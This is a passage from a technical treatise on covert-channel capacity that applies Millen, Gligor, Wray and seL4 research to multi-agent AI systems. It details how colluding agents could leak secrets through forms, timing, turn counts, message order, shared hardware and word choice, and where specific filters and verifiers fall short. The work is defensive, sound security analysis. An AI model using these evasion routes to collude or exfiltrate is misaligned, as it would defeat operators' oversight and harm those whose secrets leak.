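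In many storage channels, the time needed to send a bit depends on the bit before it. Shannon solved the same problem in telegraphy, where one space may not follow another, by giving the channel a set of states. Millen adapted this solution to covert channels in 1989.

Gligor's guide applies it to the inode table in Secure Xenix, a table of limited size with an entry for each file in use. The sender fills the table to send a 1 and leaves room in it to send a 0. The receiver tries to open a file and sees whether the attempt fails. If the table is already full, the sender can send another 1 without doing anything. There are four cases:

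| Table before | Bit sent | Table after | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | Full | 18.0 |
| Full | 0 | Not full | 18.4 |
| Not full | 0 | Not full | 18.2 |
| Not full | 1 | Full | 30.0 |

Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds and closing one takes 0.2. Each case also includes two context switches of 3 milliseconds, in which the processor changes from one program to the other.

Let F(t) be the number of signals of length t that begin with the table full, and G(t) the number that begin with it not full. Sorting the signals by their first bit gives one equation for each state:

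F(t) = F(t − 18) + G(t − 18.4)

G(t) = G(t − 18.2) + F(t − 30)

If both counts grow like xᵗ, the two equations can hold together only when

(1 − x⁻¹⁸)(1 − x⁻¹⁸·²) = x⁻⁴⁸·⁴

The largest solution is x = 1.0336, so the capacity is log₂ x = 0.04763 bits per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second. The guide prints x with an extra zero, as 1.003356, but its final figure is right. A channel with more states needs more equations, and the largest solution again gives the capacity.

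### The Tsai–Gligor estimate

In 1988 Tsai and Gligor published a quicker estimate:

B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

Here b is the number of bits sent per cycle, usually one. Tr is the average time the receiver takes to read the bit and reset the channel, Ts is the average time the sender takes to set it, and Tcs is the time for one context switch. For the inode table, Tr is 12.1 milliseconds, Ts is 3.05 milliseconds, and the two context switches take 6 milliseconds in total. Sending one bit every 21.15 milliseconds gives a rate of 47.28 bits per second, within 1% of Millen's result.

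Because the formula uses plain averages, it gives the rate of one simple code in which 0s and 1s are equally common. The true capacity may be higher but cannot be lower. In the guide's other example, the receiver tries to delete a directory, which succeeds in 0.18 seconds if the directory is empty and fails after 3.02 seconds if the sender has put a file in it. The guide gives a rate of 0.572 bits per second by the quick formula but a capacity of only 0.512 by Millen's method. The second figure must be a slip, since the x printed beside it, 1.00051598, works out at 0.744 bits per second.

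With that correction, the quick formula is 23% too low. A 1 takes over three seconds to send in this channel, so the best code consists mostly of 0s. In Gligor's experience, the two methods differed by at most 20% when 0s and 1s took similar times, but they could differ widely after a defender slowed down only some operations. For example, if a defender adds 100 milliseconds to every failed attempt to open a file, the quick formula gives 14 bits per second for the inode table channel, while Millen's method gives 18 because it accounts for the sender's ability to respond by using fewer 1s.

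### Adding noise

In a noisy channel, the receiver sometimes gets the wrong symbol. The simplest model is the binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit with probability p. Its capacity, in bits per use, is

C = 1 − H(p)

Here H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, calculated with the formula given earlier. It measures how uncertain the receiver remains about each bit after getting it. If the channel flips 1% of bits, the capacity is 0.92 bits per use, and if it flips 10%, the capacity is 0.53. Flipping 10% of bits reduces the capacity by much more than 10% because the receiver does not know which bits are wrong, so the sender has to add redundancy to correct them. At 50% the output is unrelated to the input, so the capacity is zero.

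Covert channels are often noisy in one direction only. In the package cache from the earlier example, another agent may fetch a package that the contracts agent skipped. This turns a 0 into a 1, but nothing turns a 1 into a 0 unless the cache discards packages. If one in ten 0s becomes a 1 and no 1s change, the capacity is 0.76 bits per use, compared with 0.53 for a symmetric channel, where 0s and 1s both flip at that rate.

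The processor channel behaves the same way, because a third program's job can make a 0 look like a 1. Moskowitz and colleagues showed that its capacity is still the logarithm of the solution to a short equation. When one 0 in ten is read as a 1, the capacity drops from 0.69 to 0.49 bits per unit of time.

The noise in a covert channel depends on everyone else who uses the system. Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) illustrates this with a machine that stores a single bit, which any user can flip. The sender either flips the bit or leaves it alone, and the receiver then reads it. If nobody else flips the bit, the sender conveys one bit per trial. If the other users flip it an even number of times with probability q, the capacity is 1 − H(q) bits per trial, where H is the binary entropy function. The capacity falls to zero when an even and an odd number of flips are equally likely.

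Millen also proved that if a sending program does not interfere with a receiving program, in Goguen and Meseguer's sense, and acts independently of all other users, the capacity between them is zero. But zero capacity does not imply noninterference. The sender in this example interferes with the receiver, because removing a flip changes what the receiver sees, yet other users' random flips can reduce the capacity to zero. Noninterference in effect assumes that the attacker knows or controls what all the other users do.

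### Why the estimates were usually too high

According to Gligor's guide, evaluators had to assume that the channel was noiseless, that only the sender and receiver were running, and that the two needed almost no time to synchronize. For each channel, they picked the fastest operations that could carry a signal. They also used the shortest context-switch time they could measure, repeating the measurement a hundred thousand times if necessary.

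All of these choices raise the estimate. Other programs can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but an evaluator could not rely on this, since an attacker might wait until the machine was quiet. An evaluator also could not predict how long the two programs would take to synchronize, because they would have agreed on a procedure in private. In *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, Shieh (1999) found that the highest measured rates were below the estimates because of noise and the load from other users. Some channels worked by using up a shared resource, which slowed the machine so much that they carried less than one bit per second.

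The assumption about synchronization is also safe for AI agents. Two models without a shared code may need a long time to establish one, or may never do so. Treating that time as zero can only overstate how much they could send.

The quick formula can also underestimate a channel's capacity, as the directory example shows. Measurements depend on disk speed, processor speed and memory size, so a figure from one machine may be too low for a faster one. Similarly, a figure measured on an agent's scaffold may be too low after its operator moves to faster servers or a faster model.

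### Several channels at once

Measuring channels one at a time can also underestimate their combined capacity. The TCSEC did not require evaluators to combine channels, though Gligor recommended that they consider it. For channels that run in parallel, he approximated the total by leaving out the context switches and adding up the rates. Two programs with several channels like the inode table can set many bits before handing over the processor, which spreads the switching time across all of them. Without the 6 milliseconds of switching, each of those channels would carry about 66 bits per second instead of 47.

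Shieh pointed out that the sum is a maximum, and that channels that depend on each other may not reach it. In Trusted Xenix, a later version of Secure Xenix, the operation that creates a file checks three shared resources in turn and stops at the first one that causes an error. The receiver can therefore see only four outcomes: an error at one of the three checks, or no error. Four outcomes convey two bits, whereas three independent channels would convey three.

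### Upper bounds and lower bounds

A channel's calculated capacity is an upper bound on how much it can carry, because no code can exceed it. Building a sender and a receiver and measuring what gets through gives a lower bound, because a better code might carry more.

Even a simple channel can have a large gap between the two. In the job queue from the earlier example, the contracts agent sends a number by submitting that many jobs. Suppose each job takes 0.1 seconds to submit, everything else in a round takes 5 seconds, and the queue is empty again before the next round. An obvious code sends a fixed number of bits per round and makes every round long enough for the largest number. Its best rate is about 0.62 bits per second, with four or five bits per round. Shannon's equation, with a separate symbol for every possible number of jobs, gives a capacity of 0.83 bits per second. To get close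 to that, the sender would use small numbers more often and start each round as soon as the previous one finished. A tester who tried only the obvious code would underestimate the capacity by a quarter.

The gap could be much larger for AI agents, because nobody knows how good a code two models might find. An upper bound doesn't depend on the code they use. Suppose the contracts agent may tell the website agent about deadlines only by filling in a form with a date in the coming year, one of four statuses and one of eight teams. There are 365 × 4 × 8 = 11,680 ways to fill it in, so each form conveys at most log₂ 11,680, or 13.5 bits. This limit holds however intelligent the agents are and whatever they have learned to notice.

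*Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an untrusted model that runs in a web browser and assigns the user to a category for advertisers. A small piece of trusted code checks the model's answer against a fixed list, randomly changes some answers, and releases at most one label per website per week. The capacities of the label's four parts add up to about 5.3 bits per website per week, however malicious the model is. At that rate, an 18-bit code identifying the user's browser would take more than three weeks to leak. The calculation covers only the label's content, so if the model could also choose when to produce a label, the timing would need a separate limit.

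Counting can also work for free text if something restricts which texts may pass. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who takes over a server running a language model and hides the model's weights, the numbers that define it, in its replies to users. A separate trusted server reruns a random sample of the replies with the same random seed. An honest server would nearly always produce the same tokens, apart from small differences caused by hardware rounding, so the trusted server flags any reply whose differences are unlikely to come from rounding.

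If at most M replies to a prompt would pass a check, a reply that passes conveys at most log₂ M bits. Rinberg and colleagues set a threshold of τ bits per token, which limits a reply of ℓ tokens to ℓτ bits, however the attacker encodes them. At 0.1 bits per token, a reply of 500 tokens could hide at most 50 bits. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to below 0.5%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

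An upper bound holds for every code, but only on the channel that the analyst has described. This bound applies to a server that has been tampered with. It does not cover a model that colludes by hiding messages in its own choice of words, because rerunning the model would reproduce the same words and the checker would pass them. The bound also assumes that the attacker cannot signal through timing.

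*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) reports both an upper bound and measured results for a filter on an agent's outgoing messages. The filter rounds the average brightness of each image to one of eight levels, so brightness can convey at most three bits per image under any code. For most other channels, Metere wrote fifteen programs that hid bits in spacing, synonyms, pixels or sound, and measured how much a matching decoder recovered. With every defence switched on, the decoders recovered nothing from the text programs.

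The result for text is a lower bound of zero, although Metere calls it a residual capacity of zero. It shows only that the filter defeats those programs. A sender could instead encode bits in its choice of which true facts to mention, and software that rewords a message without changing its meaning would preserve that signal. Metere also acknowledges that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

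A test in which two current models try to pass each other a secret would have the same limitation. If they managed ten bits per message, the channel's capacity would be at least ten bits per message. If they failed, the test would show only that these models did not find a working code with the prompts and practice they had. Later models might succeed on the same channel, even though its capacity had not changed.

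Tests are still useful when the upper bound is too high to be reassuring, as it usually is for free text. They show whether there is a problem now, but operators need to repeat them for each new model. If a form or a fixed list lowers the upper bound to a level the operator can accept, the operator doesn't need to test the models.

### Rates per message, per task and per group

Bits per second was a suitable measure for two programs running at full speed on one machine. An AI agent may wait a minute for a tool or a day for someone's approval, so its rate per second may reflect the delays more than the channel. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, distinguish capacity per unit of time from capacity per use of the channel. If every use takes the same time, capacity per unit of time equals capacity per use divided by that time. For agents, the natural use is one message or one tool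 call, and capacity per use stays the same when the system speeds up.

A channel with a low long-run rate can still leak seriously. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel whose first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second two ticks, the third four, and so on. Its capacity is zero because the average rate falls towards zero, yet it delivers four bits without error in the first 15 ticks. They argue that evaluators should therefore consider how long the secret is and how accurately it has to arrive, as well as capacity.

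The package cache has the same property. Each package works only once, so a list of a thousand can convey at most a thousand bits. The cache's long-run capacity is therefore zero, but a thousand bits is nearly twice the length of the 512-bit encryption key that Millen suggested was probably a user's most valuable information. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, however, Millen said the real concern is whether someone can set up a recurrent channel that yields a large or unbounded amount of data. That is the right concern when the secret is a customer database, but it is less helpful for collusion, where one bit may be enough to tell a rival's agent to bid high.

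A total per task covers both cases. For each channel, the operator multiplies the most bits per use by the most uses the scaffold allows in one task, and then adds up the results. With some invented limits, the contracts agent might have:

| Channel | Most bits per use | Most uses per task | Most bits per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline form | 13.5 | 20 | 270 |
| Job queue, up to seven jobs | 3 | 10 | 30 |
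| Package cache | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | | | 350 |

The total leaves out the order of the actions. There are about 2⁹⁸ ways to arrange 20 forms, 10 rounds of the queue and 50 fetches, so a receiver that could see the whole order might get another 98 bits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar trick on networks, where a sender encodes information in the order it merges packets from several streams. The operator could remove this signal by having the scaffold run each kind of action on a fixed schedule.

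For a group of agents, the operator has to add up their individual totals. A hundred contracts agents with the limits above could leak 35,000 bits in a round of tasks. Agents could also divide a secret among themselves. If 512 agents each leak one bit of a 512-bit key, none of them would exceed a per-agent limit. Rinberg and colleagues raise the same possibility with 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of a model.

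Even a very strict limit on leakage per token can allow a large total leak if a cluster produces enough tokens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* starts from the roughly 0.1 bits per token that still leak after a check like that of Rinberg and colleagues, and assumes an attacker controls every output of a cluster of 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. Such a cluster would leak about 40 million bits per second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. Rinberg and colleagues' estimate of more than 200 days assumes far less traffic.

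Adding up capacities gives a safe upper bound only if each figure holds whatever the other agents do. Suppose two agents can each flip the bit in Millen's one-bit machine, and an analyst calculates each agent's capacity while treating the other as random noise. Both capacities come out at zero, so their sum is zero too. But if the agents cooperate, one can leave the bit alone while the other signals, sending one bit per trial. An operator who suspects collusion should therefore treat all the agents that might be involved as a single sender, and count another agent's activity as noise only if there is good reason to think it acts independently.

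## Channels that signal through timing

Many of the limits calculated above hold only if the sender cannot also signal through timing. For example, the contents of the deadline form can convey at most 13.5 bits, but the contracts agent could convey more by choosing when to send it. Timing channels are hard to close because almost everything a program does slightly changes the timing of something else on the same machine.

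### Wray's two clocks

Wray (1992) questioned whether every covert channel is either a storage channel or a timing channel, and proposed a new model of timing channels. In this model, a timing channel needs two clocks. A clock is any series of events that the receiver can observe, such as the ticks of the system clock, the replies from a disk, or the receiver's own progress through a loop of instructions. The sender must be able to speed up or delay one of the clocks, and the receiver detects the change by comparing that clock with the other.

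The shared processor in the earlier capacity example fits this model. The sender can delay the receiver's jobs, and the receiver uses the system clock as its reference. Gligor called such channels fundamental because they appear wherever programs share processors, memory or other hardware, no matter how carefully the designers specify the trusted computing base.

An analyst can also use the model to search for channels by listing the clocks that a receiver can observe, taking them in pairs, and checking whether a sender could disturb one relative to the other. Wray argued that this procedure and Kemmerer's shared resource matrix could together find every channel in a system. That is true only if the list of clocks is complete, and clocks are easy to overlook.

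The disk-arm channel, which Marvin Schaefer discovered, has a clock of this kind. A disk arm moves across numbered tracks and serves nearby requests first. The receiver reads track 50, which leaves the arm there. The sender then reads track 40 to send a 0 or track 60 to send a 1. The receiver then requests tracks 30 and 70 at the same time. The data from track 30 arrives first if the arm is at 40, and the data from track 70 arrives first if it is at 60.

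The sender changes a stored state, the position of the arm, as in a storage channel. The receiver cannot read that position, so it infers it from the order of two replies, as in a timing channel, although it never looks at the time. Millen joked that Wray had described this as a timing channel with a storage exploitation, or maybe the reverse. The channel is less puzzling in terms of the two clocks, because each reply is the reference for the other. Removing the system clock therefore does not stop it. Returning the replies in the order of the requests would hide which one finished first, though a receiver with a clock could still time the first reply.

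### The capacity of a queue

Suppose the contracts agent submits jobs to a shared machine, and the website agent can see when each job finishes. The contracts agent can encode a message in the gaps between jobs, but the machine takes a varying time over each one, which disturbs the gaps. Venkat Anantharam and Sergio Verdú calculated how much of the message survives in *Bits Through Queues* (1996). They considered service times that follow an exponential distribution, in which a job that has already run for a while is no closer to finishing than a new one. If the machine completes μ jobs per second on average while it is busy, the capacity is

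C = μ/e nats per second

Here e is about 2.718, and a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits. A sender who submits λ jobs per second at random moments can convey λ ln(μ/λ) nats per second. When the sender submits few jobs, the gaps between them are almost undisturbed, but there are few gaps to carry information. Submitting many jobs creates a backlog, so the machine rather than the sender determines when each job finishes. The sender conveys the most information per second at λ = μ/e, where each job conveys one nat.

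For a machine that completes ten jobs per second, the sender should submit about 3.7 per second. The capacity is then 10/e = 3.68 nats per second, or about 5.3 bits per second.

Other queues can exceed this figure. Anantharam and Verdú also proved that, among all service times with the same average, the exponential distribution gives the lowest capacity. If every job took exactly 0.1 seconds, the gaps would reach the receiver unchanged, and only the precision of the receiver's clock would limit the channel. Shannon's counting method gives a capacity of about 49 bits per second if the website agent sees finishing times in whole milliseconds. If it sees them in whole seconds, it can only count how many jobs finished in each second, from none to ten, which conveys at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits each second.

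### Removing or blurring the reference clock

According to Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Steven Lipner considered in 1975 giving each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. For example, a program's clock might advance one millisecond for every 100,000 instructions the program runs and stop while the program waits. A receiver then reads the same time whether or not the sender has made it wait.

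Timing channels are hard to close because users can measure time outside the system. Someone with a watch can notice that the screen is slow. Lipner concluded that a system could close Lampson's storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. Closing the channels that Lampson called covert, such as the load on the machine, seemed to reduce performance unreasonably and might be impossible where programs share physical resources.

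Later systems combined virtual time with a limit on what outsiders can observe. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) describes a cloud system that gives programs a deterministic view of time, so they have no useful reference clock inside the cloud. Deterland also paces the programs' input and output, which limits how fast an observer with an outside clock can gain information.

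Fuzzy time is a less drastic approach that makes the clocks inaccurate. Wei-Ming Hu of Digital Equipment Corporation described it in 1991 as a set of techniques for the VAX security kernel, which was meant to meet class A1. The techniques addressed a hardware channel that could carry more than 1,000 bits per second. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* explains that several processors reached the same memory over a shared connection, called a bus. In each millisecond, the sender either flooded the bus with requests or made none. The receiver made requests constantly and counted how many finished.

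Under fuzzy time, the kernel intercepts every event that could serve as a clock, including timer signals, completed disk operations and data arriving from other devices. It holds these events and delivers them together at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. It also rounds the system time to the nearest tenth of a second. The receiver therefore gets about 50 counts per second instead of 1,000. The sender can try to compensate by using more levels of load, but sixteen levels instead of two would only quadruple the number of bits per count. Each processor also has its own random intervals, so the sender does not know when the receiver's counts begin and end.

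Hu reported that the channel then carried less than ten bits per second. Gray learned from the developers that they had obtained this figure by building a sender and a receiver and measuring how fast the two could communicate, so it was a lower bound on the capacity. Gray tried to calculate the capacity itself but could not, because even for a tenth of a second, the calculation meant finding the best probabilities for 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of signals. Trostle (1993) analyzed a model of a fuzzy time system with the same average interval and found a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second, well above the rate Hu reported. Trostle suggested several further countermeasures, including a redesigned scheduler.

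Digital's developers reported that fuzzy time accounted for 5–6% of processor use on benchmarks with several programs running. Gray pointed out that this measured throughput rather than response time. Each disk request has to wait for the next interval to end, and so does the reply, which would typically add 20 milliseconds or more. Programs that need an accurate clock, such as those that control machinery in real time, may not run at all. The kernel also needs a lot of random data, and the developers accepted lower-quality random numbers to get enough. This is a risk because much of the protection disappears if an attacker can predict the intervals, or even work them out afterwards.

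Gray instead left the clocks accurate and interfered with the bus. Every 10 milliseconds, a central random number generator sets all the processors to use the bus in either a secure mode or a faster, insecure one. Staying in secure mode permanently would close the channel. If the generator picks the insecure mode a tenth of the time, only about ten intervals per second can carry a signal. With this method, called probabilistic partitioning, Gray could calculate exactly how much capacity remains for a given loss of performance.

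A more basic weakness of random noise is that a receiver can average away independent errors by repeating a measurement. If random delays typically vary by ten seconds, the average of 400 delays varies by only half a second, so a deliberate delay of one second starts to become detectable. Tor Browser and another modified browser later added random errors to their clocks so that a malicious page could not time events accurately. According to *Deterministic Browser* (2017), this only makes an attack take longer, and a browser with deterministic time could provably prevent it.

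### Controlling when events reach the receiver

A defender can also leave the receiver's reference clock alone and control the events that the sender tries to time. The simplest method Millen had seen in use was a setting that added a chosen number of milliseconds to every system call. Raising it can slow a channel as much as the operator likes, but it also slows legitimate programs.

The US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump addresses a timing channel that permitted communication creates. Suppose the website agent may send public information up to the contracts agent. The website agent needs to know that each message arrived, so the contracts agent acknowledges it. The contracts agent can then send secrets down by varying how long it takes to acknowledge. The Pump, which Kang and Moskowitz introduced in 1993, puts a buffer between the sender and receiver. It stores each message, acknowledges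 it after a random delay, and delivers it to the receiver separately.

This makes the channel slower but does not close it. The Pump bases its average delay on how quickly the receiver has recently been accepting messages, because a fast sender would otherwise fill the buffer. A receiver can still signal by working slowly for a long stretch and then quickly for another. A simpler solution may work for AI agents, since their messages are small. A scaffold could reserve enough storage for a whole task's messages and acknowledge each one immediately. The acknowledgement would then reveal nothing about the receiver, but the sender could no longer use it to confirm that anyone had read the message.

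Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, developed a method that limits how much a sender can leak over time. A timing mitigator surrounds the program, predicts when each output will be ready, and releases outputs on that schedule. The receiver learns something new from the timing only when an output is late and the mitigator has to make a new, slower prediction.

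For example, a scaffold might release one message from the contracts agent every second. Each time no message is ready on schedule, the scaffold doubles the interval, first to two seconds, then to four, and so on. After k of these failures, at least 2ᵏ − 1 seconds must have passed, so at most 16 can occur in a day. Each failure can happen at one of at most 86,400 moments or not at all, which conveys at most 16.4 bits, so the total for the day is at most about 262 bits. Without the mitigator, the agent could convey 86,400 bits a day by choosing each second whether to send a message.

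Over a year, the same calculation allows 24 failures and about 598 bits. Whatever code the sender uses, the total leak after time T grows in proportion to (log T)², so its average rate approaches zero.

The slowdown depends on how regular the program's output is. After 16 failures, the contracts agent could send only one message every 18 hours, even if none of the failures was an attempt to signal. An agent that alternates between short replies and long research would reach that point quickly. Askarov and colleagues' mitigators let an operator choose the bound on leakage and accept a corresponding loss of performance. For instance, an operator might reset the interval to one second every morning, which would allow another 262 bits of leakage each day.

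### Time protection in seL4

The methods above hide or delay the effects of the sender's actions, whereas time protection is meant to prevent those effects. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) added it to seL4 in *Time Protection*. seL4 is a small operating system kernel with machine-checked proofs that its code matches its specification. An earlier proof had shown that no machine state the kernel handles can serve as a storage channel, but it did not cover timing.

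The timing channels they wanted to close come from records of recent activity that processors keep in order to run faster. The best known are caches, which hold recently used data. What one program leaves there can affect how fast the next program runs. Ge and colleagues set five requirements for programs that take turns on one processor core:

1. The kernel clears the core's own caches and similar records whenever it switches between programs that must stay isolated.
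2. Each isolated group of programs gets its own copy of the kernel, and its own part of any larger cache that the kernel does not clear.
3. The kernel uses the little data that the groups still share in the same way at every switch.
4. Since clearing a cache takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, the kernel always waits for the longest time it could take.
5. The kernel blocks or divides up interrupts, the signals by which devices demand attention, so that one group cannot use them to disturb another.

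An experiment showed why separate copies of the kernel were necessary. When everything except the kernel was partitioned, a sender could signal by choosing which of three harmless requests to make, or by making none. The receiver learned 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. Separate kernels reduced this to 0.0006 bits every two milliseconds, and Ge and colleagues regarded the channel as closed or negligible. Whether it is negligible depends on the secret. If all of the remaining measurement were real signal, the channel would carry 0.3 bits per second, enough to leak a 512-bit key in about half an hour.

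They measured each channel by its mutual information, the average number of bits the receiver learns from each signal. Because random variation alone produces a small positive figure, they shuffled the data to destroy any real connection between the signals and the measurements, calculated the figure again, and repeated this 100 times. Only a result above the range expected from the shuffled data counted as evidence of a leak. Some of the results, in thousandths of a bit, were:

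| Part of the processor | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| Cache of memory addresses | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

The numbers in brackets are the highest values compatible with no leak. The Intel processor's second-level cache clearly still leaked, but at about a fiftieth of the original amount per signal. The measurement for its first-level instruction cache was also slightly above the limit. The paper acknowledges that such measurements can never prove that there is no leak.

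Clearing the first-level caches took up to 27 microseconds on the Intel processor, including the slowdown from refilling them afterward. If the kernel switches programs every 10 milliseconds, that is less than 0.3% of the time. Clearing all the caches would take about half a millisecond, or 5%, so the kernel divides the larger ones instead.

Time protection does not stop a covert channel over the memory bus between programs running at the same time on different cores. Ge and colleagues thought this channel was probably impossible to prevent on the hardware of the time, and aimed only to stop side channels in that setting. They also considered covert channels in a public cloud impossible to prevent, because customers' machines can communicate with the outside world anyway. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) took a step towards a proof by formally describing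 time protection in a way that connects it to seL4's existing proofs. But it noted that contemporary processors lacked the mechanisms an operating system would need to remove timing channels completely, even between programs that must not communicate at all.

### The clocks an agent can use

A language model on its own has no sense of duration. It reads text, and the scaffold can pause it for an hour between two tool results without changing that text. Virtual time therefore suits an AI agent better than it suited Lipner's users, who could look at their watches. The scaffold can stop the agent at any moment and control what it learns about the time. But useful tools also give the agent ways to measure time, and each needs a different remedy.

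**Timestamps** are the most obvious timing channel. A scaffold may put the time on messages, log entries and files. Suppose the contracts agent sends 20 deadline forms during an hour-long task, at most one per second, and the website agent sees when each arrives. There are about 2¹⁷⁵ ways to choose the 20 moments, so the timing could convey about 175 bits on top of the 270 that the forms can hold. Deleting the timestamps may not help, because an agent that can run commands can check the time whenever a form arrives.

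Batching is more reliable. If the scaffold holds the forms and delivers them every five minutes in alphabetical order, the website agent learns only how many arrive in each of the twelve batches, which conveys at most 26 bits. A single delivery at the end would convey nothing through timing, as long as the contracts agent always has to send exactly 20 forms. How much the delay matters depends on the work. A message about a deadline can usually wait five minutes, but two agents that need 40 alternating messages to fix a bug would take more than three hours.

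A fixed schedule can shorten the wait, but its empty slots may still carry a signal. If the scaffold delivers one form every three minutes and the contracts agent may skip a turn, each slot conveys up to one bit. Network engineers often fill such gaps with dummy messages, which works against an eavesdropper who cannot read them, but a colluding receiver can tell that a form is a dummy. The contracts agent would have to send a real form in every slot, or the scaffold could apply predictive mitigation and slow the schedule after each gap.

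**Tool latency** reaches a model only if something turns it into text. A scaffold might report that a command took 4.2 seconds, or return an error when a tool exceeds a time limit. An agent that can run code can also time things itself. Hiding the system clock from that code would not prevent this. Kohlbrenner and Shacham (2016), in *Trusted Browsers for Uncertain Times*, showed that a web page can measure durations without asking for the time, because other browser features also act as clocks. An agent's code could likewise count how many times it repeats a calculation while it waits.

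The scaffold can remove this signal by making every call to a tool take as long as the slowest one. For the package cache, every delivery would then take as long as a fresh download, so the cache would no longer save the agents any time.

**Message order** can carry a signal in the same way as the disk arm. If the website agent makes two requests at once to services that the contracts agent also uses, the order of the answers may reveal which service is busier. To prevent this, the scaffold can wait for both answers and return them in the order of the requests. This adds little delay unless one of the services is very slow.

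**The number of turns** is an easily missed timing signal, because an agent can count its own steps even when every timestamp is removed. If the website agent takes 200 turns over other work while it waits for a form, the turn on which the form arrives could convey log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. Delivering forms only after every twentieth turn leaves 10 possible delivery times, which reduces this to 3.3 bits. The scaffold should schedule deliveries by turns rather than minutes. Otherwise, the contracts agent could slow down the website agent's tools so that the website agent completes fewer turns between deliveries. Counting turns is a form of virtual time, and its drawback is that one agent may have to wait while the other catches up.

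Running agents on separate hardware removes the delays they cause each other by sharing a machine, and the operator doesn't have to identify every clock. Sharing hardware can let agents communicate even when software isolates them. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) describes red-team agents in separate virtual machines that exchanged test secrets through shared hardware when asked to.

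Separate machines cost more because each one sits idle whenever its agent has nothing to run. The extra cost can be greater for language model servers, which save money partly by processing many users' requests together. An operator could reserve separate servers for the few agents that handle secrets, or let agents at different security levels use the same servers at different hours. But hardware separation doesn't stop the contracts agent from choosing when to send a form, so the operator still needs batches or a fixed schedule wherever the policy lets the two agents communicate.

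## How much can be hidden in ordinary text, and how much can be removed

Even with fixed schedules and separate machines, the contracts agent chooses its own words. If the company lets it write to the website agent about deadlines in ordinary English, the operator can't close the channel without blocking the deadlines too. A message may also break the policy through its phrasing alone, with no separate words for the forbidden information. For example, the policy permits a note that new prices take effect on Friday, but the note's phrasing could depend on something in a confidential contract.

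Lampson's bill raised the same difficulty, but it contains only one number, while a page of prose contains hundreds of choices. An operator who wants to limit the leak has to know how much information those choices can carry.

### The entropy ceiling

If a message has eight equally good wordings, choosing one conveys at most log₂ 8, or three bits. When some wordings are likelier than others, the limit is the entropy of the choice. For a whole text, let T be the text, X the secret, and K the task and the facts that the message is supposed to report. What the text reveals about the secret, beyond those facts, can't exceed the uncertainty about the text:

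I(X; T | K) ≤ H(T | K)

The left side is the mutual information, here what a reader who already knows K learns about X from T. The right side is the entropy of the text for the same reader before it arrives. A text's entropy is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each one given those before it. For n tokens with an average of h bits each,

H(T | K) = n × h

Rinberg and colleagues prove by contradiction that a text cannot reliably hide more random bits than its entropy. If it could, anyone could compress those bits by hiding them in the text and then compressing the text, which would break Shannon's limit on compression.

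A 500-token message with one bit of entropy per token can therefore hide at most 500 bits, nearly enough for the 512-bit key Millen had in mind. Twenty such messages could hide up to 10,000 bits in a task, compared with 270 for twenty of the deadline forms described earlier.

This ceiling applies to text that has to pass for ordinary writing. A sender that could output gibberish could choose any token from a vocabulary of 100,000 and convey 16.6 bits per token. Turning off random sampling doesn't reduce the ceiling to zero. If the software always takes the most likely token, the model will write the same note each time it is given the same contract, but a different contract may still lead to different wording. The ceiling depends on how uncertain the text is to a reader who doesn't know what the contract says.

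Text written by a model can hide roughly one bit per token, but the amount depends on what the model is writing. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of choices that open models have for each token. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the entropy in bits, which limits how much a token can hide on average. On exam questions in science and mathematics, models trained to follow instructions or to reason step by step had 1.23 to 1.31 choices per token, or 0.30 to 0.39 bits. A 500-token answer could then hide no more than about 150 to 195 bits. Stories can hide more. When writing them, one series of models had 4.05 choices per token (2.0 bits) before such training and 2.17 (1.1 bits) after it, because the training makes a model's wording more predictable.

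These figures are well below the several bits per token that the survey of threats to agents gives for messages between agents. However, Yang and colleagues left out the least likely tokens, which lowers their result somewhat. They found that unexpected feedback in the middle of a task gave models more choices, so an agent reporting a surprise may have more room to hide something than an operator would estimate from its routine messages.

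### Why hidden rates are usually lower

Few senders could reach this ceiling. According to Rinberg and colleagues, specialised programs can come close, assuming nobody alters the text on the way. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, point out that such programs can run long calculations and use a code agreed beforehand, which a language model may be unable to do as it writes. They also warn that advanced models might find methods people would not think of.

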